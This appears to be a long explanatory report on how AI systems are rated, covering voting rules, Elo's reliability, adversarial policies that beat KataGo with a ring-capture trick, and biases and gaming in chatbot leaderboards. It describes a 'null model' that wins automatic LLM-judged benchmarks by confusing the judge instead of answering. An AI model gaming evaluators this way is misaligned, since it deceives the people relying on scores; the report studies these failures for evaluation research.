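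Lanctot and colleagues prefer to treat evaluation as an election. Each task or game is a voter that ranks the players, and a voting rule combines the rankings. Evaluators then don't have to compare, for example, a video game score with an exam percentage. They can also choose a rule for its known properties. Some rules always elect the Condorcet winner, the candidate that beats every other in a head-to-head count, if there is one. Others guarantee that if two separate groups of voters choose the same winner, the combined electorate will too. No rule can guarantee both without using chance.

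Their favourite rule, maximal lotteries, does guarantee both, because it can give its answer as a set of probabilities. It finds an equilibrium much as Nash averaging does, but the payoffs are margins of victory in votes instead of log odds. A player that beats all the others gets a probability of 100 per cent. For the Go cycle, if each pair played equally often, the lottery would choose AlphaGo's value version with a probability of 62.5 per cent, Zen with 25 per cent, and the policy version with 12.5 per cent. Copies of a program would share its probability. But the rule discards information about how large the score differences were within a task, and its probabilities do not forecast who will win a match.

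Lanctot and colleagues compared several voting rules with Elo on 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation. In each of 50 trials, they ranked the players using most of the games and checked how well the ranking matched the finishing orders in the other 3,000. Copeland's rule, which scores players by the head-to-head contests they win, made significantly fewer errors than Elo, while Borda's rule, which awards points for each finishing place, made significantly more. The researchers did not test maximal lotteries, which would have needed a table of about 2.8 billion pairings. Other researchers use other game-theoretic methods for games with more than two players, such as α-Rank, which ranks strategies with a model of evolution.

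### Where cycles are common

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that cycles are most common at middling skill. They picture a game as a spinning top, with height representing strength and width representing the amount of cycling at that strength. The shape is narrow at the top because the strongest players have few weaknesses that a particular style can exploit. It is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everyone. In the middle, many styles have different weaknesses, so a player can do well against one opponent and badly against another of the same overall strength.

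To measure the width, they compute an equilibrium mix of all the players, set aside the players in it as the first cluster, and repeat with the rest. If the players have a strict order, each cluster contains one player, while in rock-paper-scissors all three moves fall in the same cluster. They tested about 1,000 programs per game on simple or miniature board games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, and 3×3 and 4×4 Go. They varied the programs' strength by changing how far each one searched, and created many random variations of each setting. In these games, the largest clusters were in the middle of the strength range.

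The narrow bottom partly reflects Czarnecki and colleagues' choice of players, which included programs built to lose. They also used 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II, and they warn that this sample reflects how AlphaStar was trained. Its developers trained later agents to beat earlier ones, so the first agents looked designed to lose. Not every game has this shape. In Colonel Blotto, the clusters keep growing as play improves, because a strong player has to vary its division of troops unpredictably.

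Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, each strategy opens by placing stones in a pattern that identifies it to its opponent, and the two then win or lose according to a prearranged table. This shows that the rules of Go allow such cycles, but players trying to win would not play this way.

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same pattern among people in samples from a collection of over a billion online games. They found the most cycles at ratings between 1300 and 1700. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar peak in more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. But the chess analysis compared rating bands rather than individual players, so a cycle meant, for example, that one band did better than expected against another. It did not show that three individuals would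 beat one another in turn. Where two bands had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues used Elo's forecast instead, which is always transitive. These gaps are most likely at the highest and lowest ratings, where there are fewest players, so the method may account for some of the decline in cycles there.

Bertrand and colleagues studied individual players, but only strong ones. Among chess players rated at least 2200 who had met more than 80 times, they recovered a fully transitive game. StarCraft II players looked less transitive, even in pairs that had met more than 200 times.

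### Why Elo still predicts well

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) found in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that, despite these problems, Elo often predicts results at least as well as the richer models. They collected eight sets of real results, from chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, the board game Renju, the card game Hearthstone, and votes between chatbots in Chatbot Arena.

Tang and colleagues first tested whether the Bradley-Terry model was true. They split the games in half at random and fitted ratings to one half. Then they fitted the model to the other half, with and without information from the first set of ratings. If the model were true, this information would not improve the fit beyond chance. It did in chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft and Renju. In Hearthstone and Chatbot Arena, the original test found no improvement beyond chance, and they rejected the model only after constructing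 the additional information differently. Those two rejections are weaker evidence, because a second attempt makes a false positive more likely. The chess data, by contrast, included 11.6 million games, so even a tiny departure from the model would be statistically significant.

They then used several rating systems to forecast each game from the earlier ones. They scored the forecasts by log loss, which penalises a system more the less probability it gave to the actual result. A lower score is better, and forecasting 50 per cent for every game gives 0.693.

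| Results | Games per player | Elo | Multidimensional Elo | Separate win rate for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.673 | 0.679 | 0.689 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

Plain Elo did better than the multidimensional version in five of the eight sets and worse in chess, Go and Hearthstone. In chess and Go, however, TrueSkill did better than both. Like Elo, TrueSkill gives each player a single strength, but it also tracks how uncertain that strength is.

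Tang and colleagues explain this by dividing a system's total loss into two parts:

total loss = loss of the best possible fit + regret

The first part is the loss the model would have even with the best settings chosen after seeing all the games. It is large when the model can't represent the game. Regret is the additional loss from learning those settings as the games are played. A richer model reduces the first part but increases regret, because it has more numbers to learn. The tennis data contain 190,230 matches among 7,245 players, who form about 26 million possible pairs. Most pairs never meet, so a system that learns each pair's win rate separately can do little better than guess. Elo has only 7,245 numbers to learn, and every match provides information about two of them.

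Tang and colleagues show that, with suitable step sizes, Elo's average regret per game is at most a constant times √(N/T), where N is the number of players and T the number of games. The bound holds even if the Bradley-Terry model is false and players' skills change. In simulations with 100,000 games, Elo predicted better than the richer models when there were 1,000 players, but the richer models could overtake it when there were 100. Hearthstone fits this explanation, because its "players" are 27 types of deck with thousands of games each. Elo remains marginally ahead on Chatbot Arena despite even more games per player, probably because Chatbot Arena's results are close to the Bradley-Terry model.

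This also helps explain why Bertrand and colleagues reached a different conclusion. Their two-number model predicted better than Elo on the data from Czarnecki's study, but those tables had a win rate for nearly every pair. They hid a fifth of the entries and tested the model by predicting them. A laboratory that plays every program against every other thousands of times can use the richer models, but a public site where each person plays a few dozen games usually has too little data for them.

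A rating system can forecast games well on average and still rank players in the wrong order. Tang and colleagues show that when every pair is equally likely to meet, Elo eventually ranks players by their average win rate. When some pairs meet more often than others, Elo can get the order wrong even if there is a true order in which each player does at least as well against every possible opponent as anyone lower down. Many chess sites pair people of similar strength, so a low average forecast error mainly reflects how well Elo predicts close matches. If A and C in Lanctot's example never met, Elo's forecast of 57 per cent for that pair would never add to its average error.

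## Can a system that beats every champion still be beaten easily?

A win rate or rating measures a player's average strength against the opponents it has met. An opponent who has studied the player's weaknesses is not typical of that group and may win every game. Average strength can therefore differ greatly from worst-case strength, which is how the player does against the opponent best suited to beating it.

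### Average strength and exploitability

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors league has 20 members, of whom 19 always choose scissors and one always chooses paper. Two newcomers each play every member equally often. One always chooses rock, and the other picks at random, giving each choice a one-third chance. With draws counted as half, they can expect these results:

| Newcomer | Against scissors players | Against the paper player | League average | Against the best possible opponent | Exploitability |
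|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 100% | 0% | 95% | 0% | 50 points |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

Exploitability measures how much a player loses to the opponent best suited to beating it:

exploitability = best opponent's expected score − value of the game

The value of the game is the score that a perfect player can guarantee, which is 50 per cent in a symmetric game. Paper scores 100 per cent against the player who always chooses rock, so that player's exploitability is 50 points, the maximum. No strategy scores more than 50 per cent against the random player, so its exploitability is zero. But the random player also scores only 50 per cent against 19 predictable opponents, so it finishes far behind in the league.

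The rock player has a 95 per cent chance of beating a random member of the league, but it will soon lose nearly every game if opponents can watch a few games before choosing how to play.

Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so nobody can calculate the best opponent for a Go program. Researchers instead train an attacker against the program and measure how often the attacker wins. That win rate is a lower bound on how often the program can be beaten, because a better attacker may exist. For the same reason, a failed attack doesn't show that a program is safe.

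### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. Visits measure the amount of search and are roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search, passes the best humans at about 128 visits, and at 4,096 is far stronger than any person.

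There were reasons to expect such a program to have few weaknesses. Training against itself gives it a chance to find and correct its own mistakes. In the spinning-top picture of Czarnecki and colleagues, cycles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) also become rarer as skill increases, which suggests that a particular style should rarely defeat a very strong player.

The attacking program, which Wang and colleagues call an adversary, could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training it could give KataGo's network any position and get the output, but it had no access to the numbers inside the network. KataGo did not learn during the attack. The adversary started with a random network and trained on games against KataGo, using KataGo's network to predict replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger versions with more search as the adversary's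 win rate rose.

The first adversary won by exploiting the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass. KataGo, playing without search, passed when it estimated that it was far ahead, although it was behind under the computer scoring rules. The adversary then passed too, and won 99.9 per cent of games this way. The adversary lost all 1,000 games of a further test in which the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early.

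Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the modified program, and this one exploited a weakness in KataGo's play. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary first builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills the remaining spaces. KataGo usually has several chances to save the ring, but for most of the game it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. The estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

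Against KataGo without the passing restriction, this adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. It won 82 per cent of 50 games at a million visits and 72 per cent of 50 at ten million, a setting that takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. With only 50 games, the last figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 84 per cent, but even the lower end is a winning record. More search made KataGo lose less often but did not eliminate the error. The researchers took five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, each at the last point where it could still have won, and gave it a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five.

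The adversary was a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. In more than 2,300 online games against the public, it ranked at around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It predicted its human opponents' moves as if they were KataGo, though Wang and colleagues doubt that a more accurate model of them would have helped much.

A win rate of 97.3 per cent corresponds to a lead of 623 Elo points. If strength lay on a single scale, this near-beginner would rank that far above a program that no person could match. Wang and colleagues looked for this kind of contradiction because it shows that an adversary is exploiting a particular weakness rather than simply being the stronger player.

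Training the adversary took an estimated 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. A version trained with about half as much won 94 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. An attacker therefore needs substantial computing power to discover the method, but far less than building a program of KataGo's strength would take.

### A person copies the method

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help during play. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. It was then the strongest program available to play on the KGS Go server. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for his win rate is about 68 to 99.8 per cent. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits.

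Pelrine even won after giving JBXKata005 nine handicap stones, which are extra moves at the start. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with that advantage would be virtually certain to beat any opponent, human or machine. A ring is so large that capturing it can outweigh the whole handicap.

Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without retraining, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, which top human players almost never beat. People have since used the same idea against both programs and against Sai and FineArt. They adapted the plan to each opponent, whereas the adversary still chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies.

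### Attempts to fix the weakness

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, set 0.08 per cent of its training games to start from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo at only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

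Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested Wu's defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. For one of these, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then retrained the adversary against the improved KataGo, repeating both steps for nine rounds. The resulting program beat all the earlier adversaries, but not the last one trained against it. The table gives the win rates of new adversaries against the defended programs.

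| Defended program | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |

The visit counts are for the defended program, and the adversary always used 600. More search always reduced the adversary's success. Each row involves a different adversary, so the higher figures for May 2024 don't show that KataGo had become easier to beat. Training the adversaries in the table still took relatively little computing power, between 9 and 26 per cent of the amount used to train their opponents.

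The nine-round defence made KataGo weaker in ordinary games. At 4,096 visits each, the original won 66 per cent of its games against the defended version, a lead of about 115 Elo points. Evaluators who ranked the two by these games would have preferred the version more vulnerable to the ring attack.

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which passes information between neighbouring points on the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether stones are safe by a local method that fails for large groups. For their remaining defence, Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. A retrained adversary still beat it 78 per cent of the time at 65,536 visits, so convolutional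 networks can't be the whole explanation for the weakness.

Wu offered a further explanation in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of their 2024 work. Fights over rings can take an enormous number of forms, depending on the size of the ring, the space inside it and the groups around it. They seldom arise when KataGo plays itself, so it gets too little practice to learn a general rule. An adversary needs only one form that still works. This fits the results of Tseng and colleagues, who needed few resources to defend against any fixed attack but could not stop newly trained ones.

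KataGo also had a weakness that did not involve rings. In the "gift attack", it lets its opponent capture two stones as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. According to Wu, the rule matters so rarely that the network does not account for it in these positions. The adversary won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. It did worse when KataGo used more visits, because the mistake becomes visible within two or three moves and a deeper search can find it.

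The newest version of KataGo tested here dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not apply to later ones. Tseng and colleagues also mention separate 2024 work on ResTNet, which combines a convolutional network with a transformer. ResTNet handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, but was still vulnerable.

### Is KataGo superhuman?

The attacks started a dispute over whether programs like KataGo should be called superhuman. In 2023 Wang and colleagues described KataGo at ten million visits as "unquestionably superhuman". A year later, *Beyond the Board* called the programs that people had learned to beat "supposedly superhuman".

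The case for calling these Go programs superhuman rests on their record against people. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, and KataGo is stronger than ELF OpenGo. Twenty straight wins support a win rate of at least 83 per cent. Wang and colleagues assumed at least 90 per cent against the best player, then used matches between programs to estimate KataGo's rating at about 4500 with 512 visits, more than 600 points above the top-ranked human. This calculation assumes that results are transitive, which their adversary showed to be false for some opponents. The rating may still be a good estimate of KataGo's strength against people who play normally.

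People who call KataGo superhuman can also point out that professionals had used it for years and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses. A computer needed about a million games to find them, playing against a copy of KataGo that never adapted. Nobody can practise against a frozen copy of a human champion, and a champion who lost to a trick would avoid it next time.

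Critics reply that Pelrine won under ordinary conditions. Chess players prepare openings with computers, and their wins still count when a computer found the idea. The kind of weakness also matters, because exploiting a flaw in a human champion's game would probably take another very strong player, while a program that loses to beginners could exploit KataGo's.

Much of the disagreement is about which people a "superhuman" program must be better than. The evidence strongly supports calling KataGo superhuman if the word means better than people who have not studied the program's weaknesses. If it means that no person could learn to beat the program, Pelrine's results refute the claim for the versions he played. There is less evidence about how people do against later versions. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, includes a March 2024 game in which Pelrine beat the December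 2023 version, but KataGo was playing without search. The researchers say that his method needs more precision as search increases and is difficult for people to learn.

Tseng and colleagues propose the term "human-robust" for a stricter standard. A program fails it if an all-knowing observer could pick a moment to hand control of a game to a person of ordinary skill who would consistently and deliberately turn a loss into a win, without hindsight. None of the programs they tested met this standard, since an amateur could defeat the ring attacks by capturing the small inner group in time. People make gross errors too. In 2006 the world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik overlooked a checkmate in one move against the program Deep Fritz. But Deep Fritz had no method for making him repeat that mistake, whereas the KataGo adversary could produce the same kind of error in game after game.

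### Evenly matched players with different weaknesses

Two programs can be evenly matched against each other even when one is much easier to exploit. Rubin (2026) reports an apparent example in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic*. The game is a two-player card game designed for AI competitions, with hidden hands and cards that change from game to game. ByteRL, the 2022 champion, chooses its moves directly from a neural network, without search. Rubin trained a network to imitate the runner-up and added search. Before each turn, this program generates possible sets of hidden cards for the opponent and picks the plan that does best on average across them.

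Rubin's search program won 51.35 per cent of 10,000 games against ByteRL under the official time limit, with a 95 per cent interval of 50.37 to 52.33. Rubin then trained separate attackers against frozen copies of the two programs, using a method other researchers had already tried on ByteRL. Once training had levelled off, the attackers won 90.1 per cent of games against ByteRL but only 61.9 per cent against a version of the search program that considered 16 possible sets of hidden cards. That is a difference of 28 points, although the search program had won only 50.5 per cent of its games against ByteRL in a separate test. Measured from an even score of 50 per cent, ByteRL's exploitability is at least 40 points and the search program's is at least 12.

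The two results are not fully comparable because the search program used different settings in each test. In the even match it considered 64 possible sets of cards and did not know which cards were in ByteRL's deck, whereas in the attack test it considered 16 but knew its opponent's deck. Knowing the deck raised the program's win rate against ByteRL from 50.5 to 59.6 per cent in another of Rubin's tests. The version under attack may therefore have been stronger than ByteRL, which could account for part of the 28 points.

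More search made attacks less successful in Go, but not here. The attackers won 69.3 per cent against a version that considered 64 sets of cards, more than against the version that considered 16. All the figures come from one method of attack, and a different method could find weaknesses in the search program that this one missed. Rubin also did not attack the program with the settings it had used in the 10,000-game match.

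## What does a win rate mean when a judge decides who won?

The rules of Go determine who won, regardless of how the winner played. Most of what people ask chatbots for, such as a travel plan or a summary of a report, has no such rules. Evaluators therefore send the same request to two systems and have a judge, either a person or another language model, pick the better answer. They treat each pick as a game result and fit ratings to the results, usually with the Bradley-Terry model.

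When a judge decides who won, a win means that the judge preferred that system's answer. It is evidence of a capability only to the extent that the judge tends to prefer answers that show more of it. Most people can tell which of two jokes they find funnier, but someone who asks how two drugs interact usually doesn't already know, and may pick the answer that sounds more confident.

A judge who makes occasional random mistakes shrinks the better system's lead but is unlikely to change the ranking. Suppose A's answer is better than B's in 90 per cent of cases, a lead of 382 Elo points. If the judge gets one case in five wrong at random, A wins 74 per cent of the time and its lead falls to 182 points, but it still ranks first. A consistent bias can reverse the ranking. If B's answers are always longer, and the judge picks the longer answer in half of all cases and the better answer in the rest,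 A wins only 45 per cent of the time, and collecting more votes makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

### Votes from the public

The best-known contest of this kind is Chatbot Arena, which opened in April 2023 and is now called Arena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe its original form in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any request, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one model, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote, so a model can't win on its developer's reputation. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes on more than 50 models.

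To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues took 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and each of two weaker models, and had graduate students at Berkeley judge them again. The students didn't know which model had written which answer. They spent three to five minutes on each pair and checked facts with search engines. They agreed with the original voters in 73 to 83 per cent of cases, and with each other in 79 to 90 per cent. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. These mistakes helped the weaker models. GPT-4 Turbo won 81 per cent of the public's votes against Llama 2 13B, but 87 per cent of one student's votes and 89 per cent of the other's. The public's votes imply a lead of about 250 points, and the students' votes imply one of 330 to 370.

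A rating also depends on what visitors ask. In another test, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B on 97 per cent of requests about programming games in Python, but on only 53 per cent of requests for film recommendations. Each topic had only 30 requests, but the gap is too large to be chance. On a site whose visitors mostly asked about films, the two models would get nearly equal ratings. Chiang and colleagues expected their visitors to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, mention a released sample of 33,000 Arena conversations that has dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The mix of requests also changes over time. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share in languages other than English rose from 24 to 44 per cent.

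Arena has responded by splitting its rankings. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in November 2025 it added eight leaderboards for occupational fields such as law and medicine, and another for the most expert-level requests, which make up 5.5 per cent of all requests.

The voters can also change. Many models on the site are fixed versions that the public has judged for months, so if people start to rate them lower, changes in the models can't be the cause. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses such models to study whether people's standards have risen. Ratings alone could miss a rise, because stricter voters may still prefer the same answer in each pair. The rise would be easier to detect by counting how often people press "both are bad".

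### Length and style

In 2024 the organisation that then ran the site tried to explain why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked above models that many users thought better. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry model:

log odds that A wins = (A's strength − B's strength) + sum of (style coefficient × style difference)

For length, the style difference is

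(length of A's answer − length of B's answer) ÷ (length of A's answer + length of B's answer)

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS did the same for the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages, and rescaled all four differences so that their coefficients could be compared.

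Length had the largest effect of the four features. Its coefficient of 0.249 means that one rescaled unit of extra length added about 43 Elo points, while the other three features added 3 to 5 points each. Removing these effects lowered GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. A version of ChatGPT-4o stayed first.

The corrected ranking may not be the true order of capability. LMSYS points out that its analysis is observational, so it can't separate the effect of length from the effects of other qualities that tend to accompany it. An answer that explains its reasoning step by step is longer and may also be better, and the correction would then remove some credit for real quality. People can also have good reasons to prefer a clear layout. The corrected ranking estimates which model people would choose if both answers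 had the same length and formatting. Someone choosing a chatbot for the public may care more about the uncorrected ranking.

Other evidence suggests that style can lead judges to make clear mistakes. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. It proposes rating accuracy and other qualities separately. This made language models better judges, especially of accuracy, but did not significantly improve the judgments of crowd workers.

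The site has kept revising its corrections. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the method to emojis and emotional tone. In August 2025 the site stopped applying style corrections to its leaderboard for models that search the web, because style had different effects there. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of ordinary one-to-one chats into battles, and found two new biases in those votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same organisation as the one they had been talking to had an advantage. Arena now includes both effects in the fit, but it can't correct for biases that nobody has thought to measure.

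### Choosing which score to publish

In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its model Llama 4 Maverick in Arena. Arena later said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the version that the public could download.

Later that month, Singh and colleagues found that developers could test unreleased models on the site under false names, see the scores, and publish only the best model. Meta tested 27 variants this way in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Between January and March, Google tested 10, and academic laboratories tested none. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that enters its own models on the site.

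Picking the best of many scores tends to select a lucky one, even if all the variants are equally good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097.

In their published reply, Arena's organisers correctly point out that the two identical copies have overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference is ordinary noise. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from the noise. The benefit is larger when each model has fewer votes. If each model has 3,000 votes against equal opponents, without ties, its rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical models will be rated about 14 points too high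 on average. Arena's own analysis gives about 11 points for the same case. With 1,000 votes each, the best of 27 would be rated about 22 points too high.

Singh and colleagues claim much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures conflict. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. Arena replies that such numbers depend on how widely the simulated variants differ, which Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. If the scores follow a bell curve, a 100-point gain from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of 65 points, and a 50-point gain from 20 variants requires 27 points.

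The two sides also disagree about variants that really differ. A lead due to luck shrinks as new votes come in after release, but a variant that voters truly prefer keeps its lead. Arena considers this a benefit of testing several variants, since a good test should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues see it as a way to tune a model to one site's voters, which can let a developer with weaker models on average overtake a better one that enters only once. Arena first responded that it publishes scores only for models that developers release. Willison objected that this doesn't address the problem of developers choosing the best score and hiding the rest.

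Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of any model it tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until it has enough new votes. If the earlier votes still count toward the score, the error shrinks gradually, so adding 3,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would halve it. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's policy as of April 2026, still allows developers to test several variants and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time.

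Frequent testing also gives developers more of the visitors' requests to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 30 per cent combined. To measure the effect of training on this data, they trained three copies of a model on mixtures containing 0, 30 and 70 per cent Arena data. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the copies won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 per cent of comparisons on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site. Their scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, did not improve. The model therefore seems to have learned to do well on Arena-like requests without becoming more knowledgeable. Arena notes that a language model judged the ArenaHard comparisons, so the gain may not carry over to human votes.

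Retiring old models can distort the ranking too. Suppose B usually beats D at one kind of task and loses to it at another. If the site retires D before visitors start asking for the second kind, B keeps its wins without the later losses. Singh and colleagues simulated four models with mixed strengths like these, and retiring one halfway through changed the order of the others. They also found that the site had practically stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although it listed only 47 as retired. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models.

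### Rankings that depend on a few votes

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) tests how many votes must be removed to change the leader. It fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes, then looks for a small set whose removal swaps the top two models. In a dataset of 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two votes was enough to swap them.

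Removing two random votes, rather than those two, would almost certainly have changed nothing. The leader and the runner-up were two versions of GPT-4, released a few months apart, so the result mainly shows that they were practically tied. In a smaller set of 3,355 comparisons, it took 92 removals, nearly 3 per cent, to put Claude v1 above GPT-4. But a developer can advertise first place however narrow the lead, and when the lead is that narrow, a few dishonest votes could decide which model ranks first. In September 2025 Arena began removing votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal.

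### When the judge is a language model

Collecting enough human votes on a new model may take weeks or months. Automatic tests are faster because a language model judges the answers. AlpacaEval 2.0, for example, has 805 fixed requests. A version of GPT-4 compares the new model's answer to each request with an answer that the same version of GPT-4 wrote in advance.

Model judges also favor long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) describes a correction that estimates which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been the same length. The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means identical rankings. This suggests that the automatic judge is a good substitute for human voters when it compares ordinary chatbots, but it is little evidence of how the judge would handle an entrant built to fool it.

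In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model" that ignores the request and always returns the same text. They compared its results with the best verified results of real models at the time.

| Test | Null model | Best verified model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
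| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Texts that contained only self-praise or a request for a high mark won less than 1 per cent of the time on AlpacaEval. The successful text confused the judge about which answers to compare. Zheng and colleagues refined it by trial and error on a public set of requests, without using the requests in the tests. Because the text was short, the length correction raised its win rate on AlpacaEval, which was 76.9 per cent without the correction.

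The null model never answers the question, so its win rate doesn't show whether it can help anyone. The KataGo adversary exploited a weakness in its opponent but still had to win under the rules of Go, whereas the null model only had to mislead the judge. All three tests in the table used GPT-4-1106-Preview, a judge from 2023, so the percentages may not hold for newer judges. Zheng and colleagues call for safeguards against cheating. In this case, anyone who read a few of the winning answers would have seen at once that they ignored the question.

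Another approach relies less on opinion and measures what happens when people use a model. Arena has done this since June 2026 in Agent Arena, which ranks models that carry out longer tasks with software tools, using signs such as whether people download the resulting files or have to ask again. These measures also need careful definition. One score originally counted how often a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. Arena changed the score on 30 September 2026 to count getting things right the first time.

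### Professional work as the contest

Visitors to a chatbot site choose their own requests and can vote after a glance. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts compare a model's work with a professional's on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. The tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. An expert judge is more likely than a casual visitor to spot a serious mistake in a legal brief or a budget, but experts' judgments also reflect their tastes, and even Chiang's carefully checked comparisons produced disagreement in 10 to 20 per cent of cases.

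In October 2025 Patwardhan and colleagues reported that the best models' work was approaching the experts' in quality. Performance was also rising roughly in a straight line over time, so that comparison is out of date for newer models. Models did better when they had more time to reason, more background on the task, and better supporting software. A score therefore describes a model in a particular set-up, and the same model may score differently in another employer's set-up.

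A win rate depends on how ties are counted. Suppose a model's work is better than the professional's in 40 tasks out of 100, equally good in 15 and worse in 45. If ties count as half, the win rate is 47.5 per cent, slightly below parity. If they count as successes, the model "matches or beats" professionals 55 per cent of the time. A small sample also makes a win rate less certain. Patwardhan and colleagues released 220 of the tasks publicly, an average of five per occupation. With one verdict per task, a 50 per cent win rate on that set would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and five tasks give almost no information about a single occupation.

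A win rate counts every loss equally, so a model that wins half its comparisons may still be less useful than a professional. The model's report may have lost because of a clumsy chart or because it left out a debt that would bankrupt the client. Suppose that in 100 tasks the model's work is worth £20 more than the professional's 50 times and £20 less 49 times, and that in the remaining task the model makes an error that costs £5,000. The model has won half the comparisons, but using it instead of the professional would cost the client about £50 per task on average. Professionals make expensive mistakes too, and the win rate doesn't show how often either side makes them.

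Patwardhan and colleagues also consider having experts oversee models, which could be cheaper and faster than experts working alone. If a task takes a professional seven hours and checking the model's version takes one, a professional who has to redo half the tasks would average four and a half hours per task. But this saving assumes that the checker recognises every bad result. If the £5,000 error is convincing enough to pass the review, most of the cost remains.

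## When AI beats human experts, is it better strategy or some other advantage?

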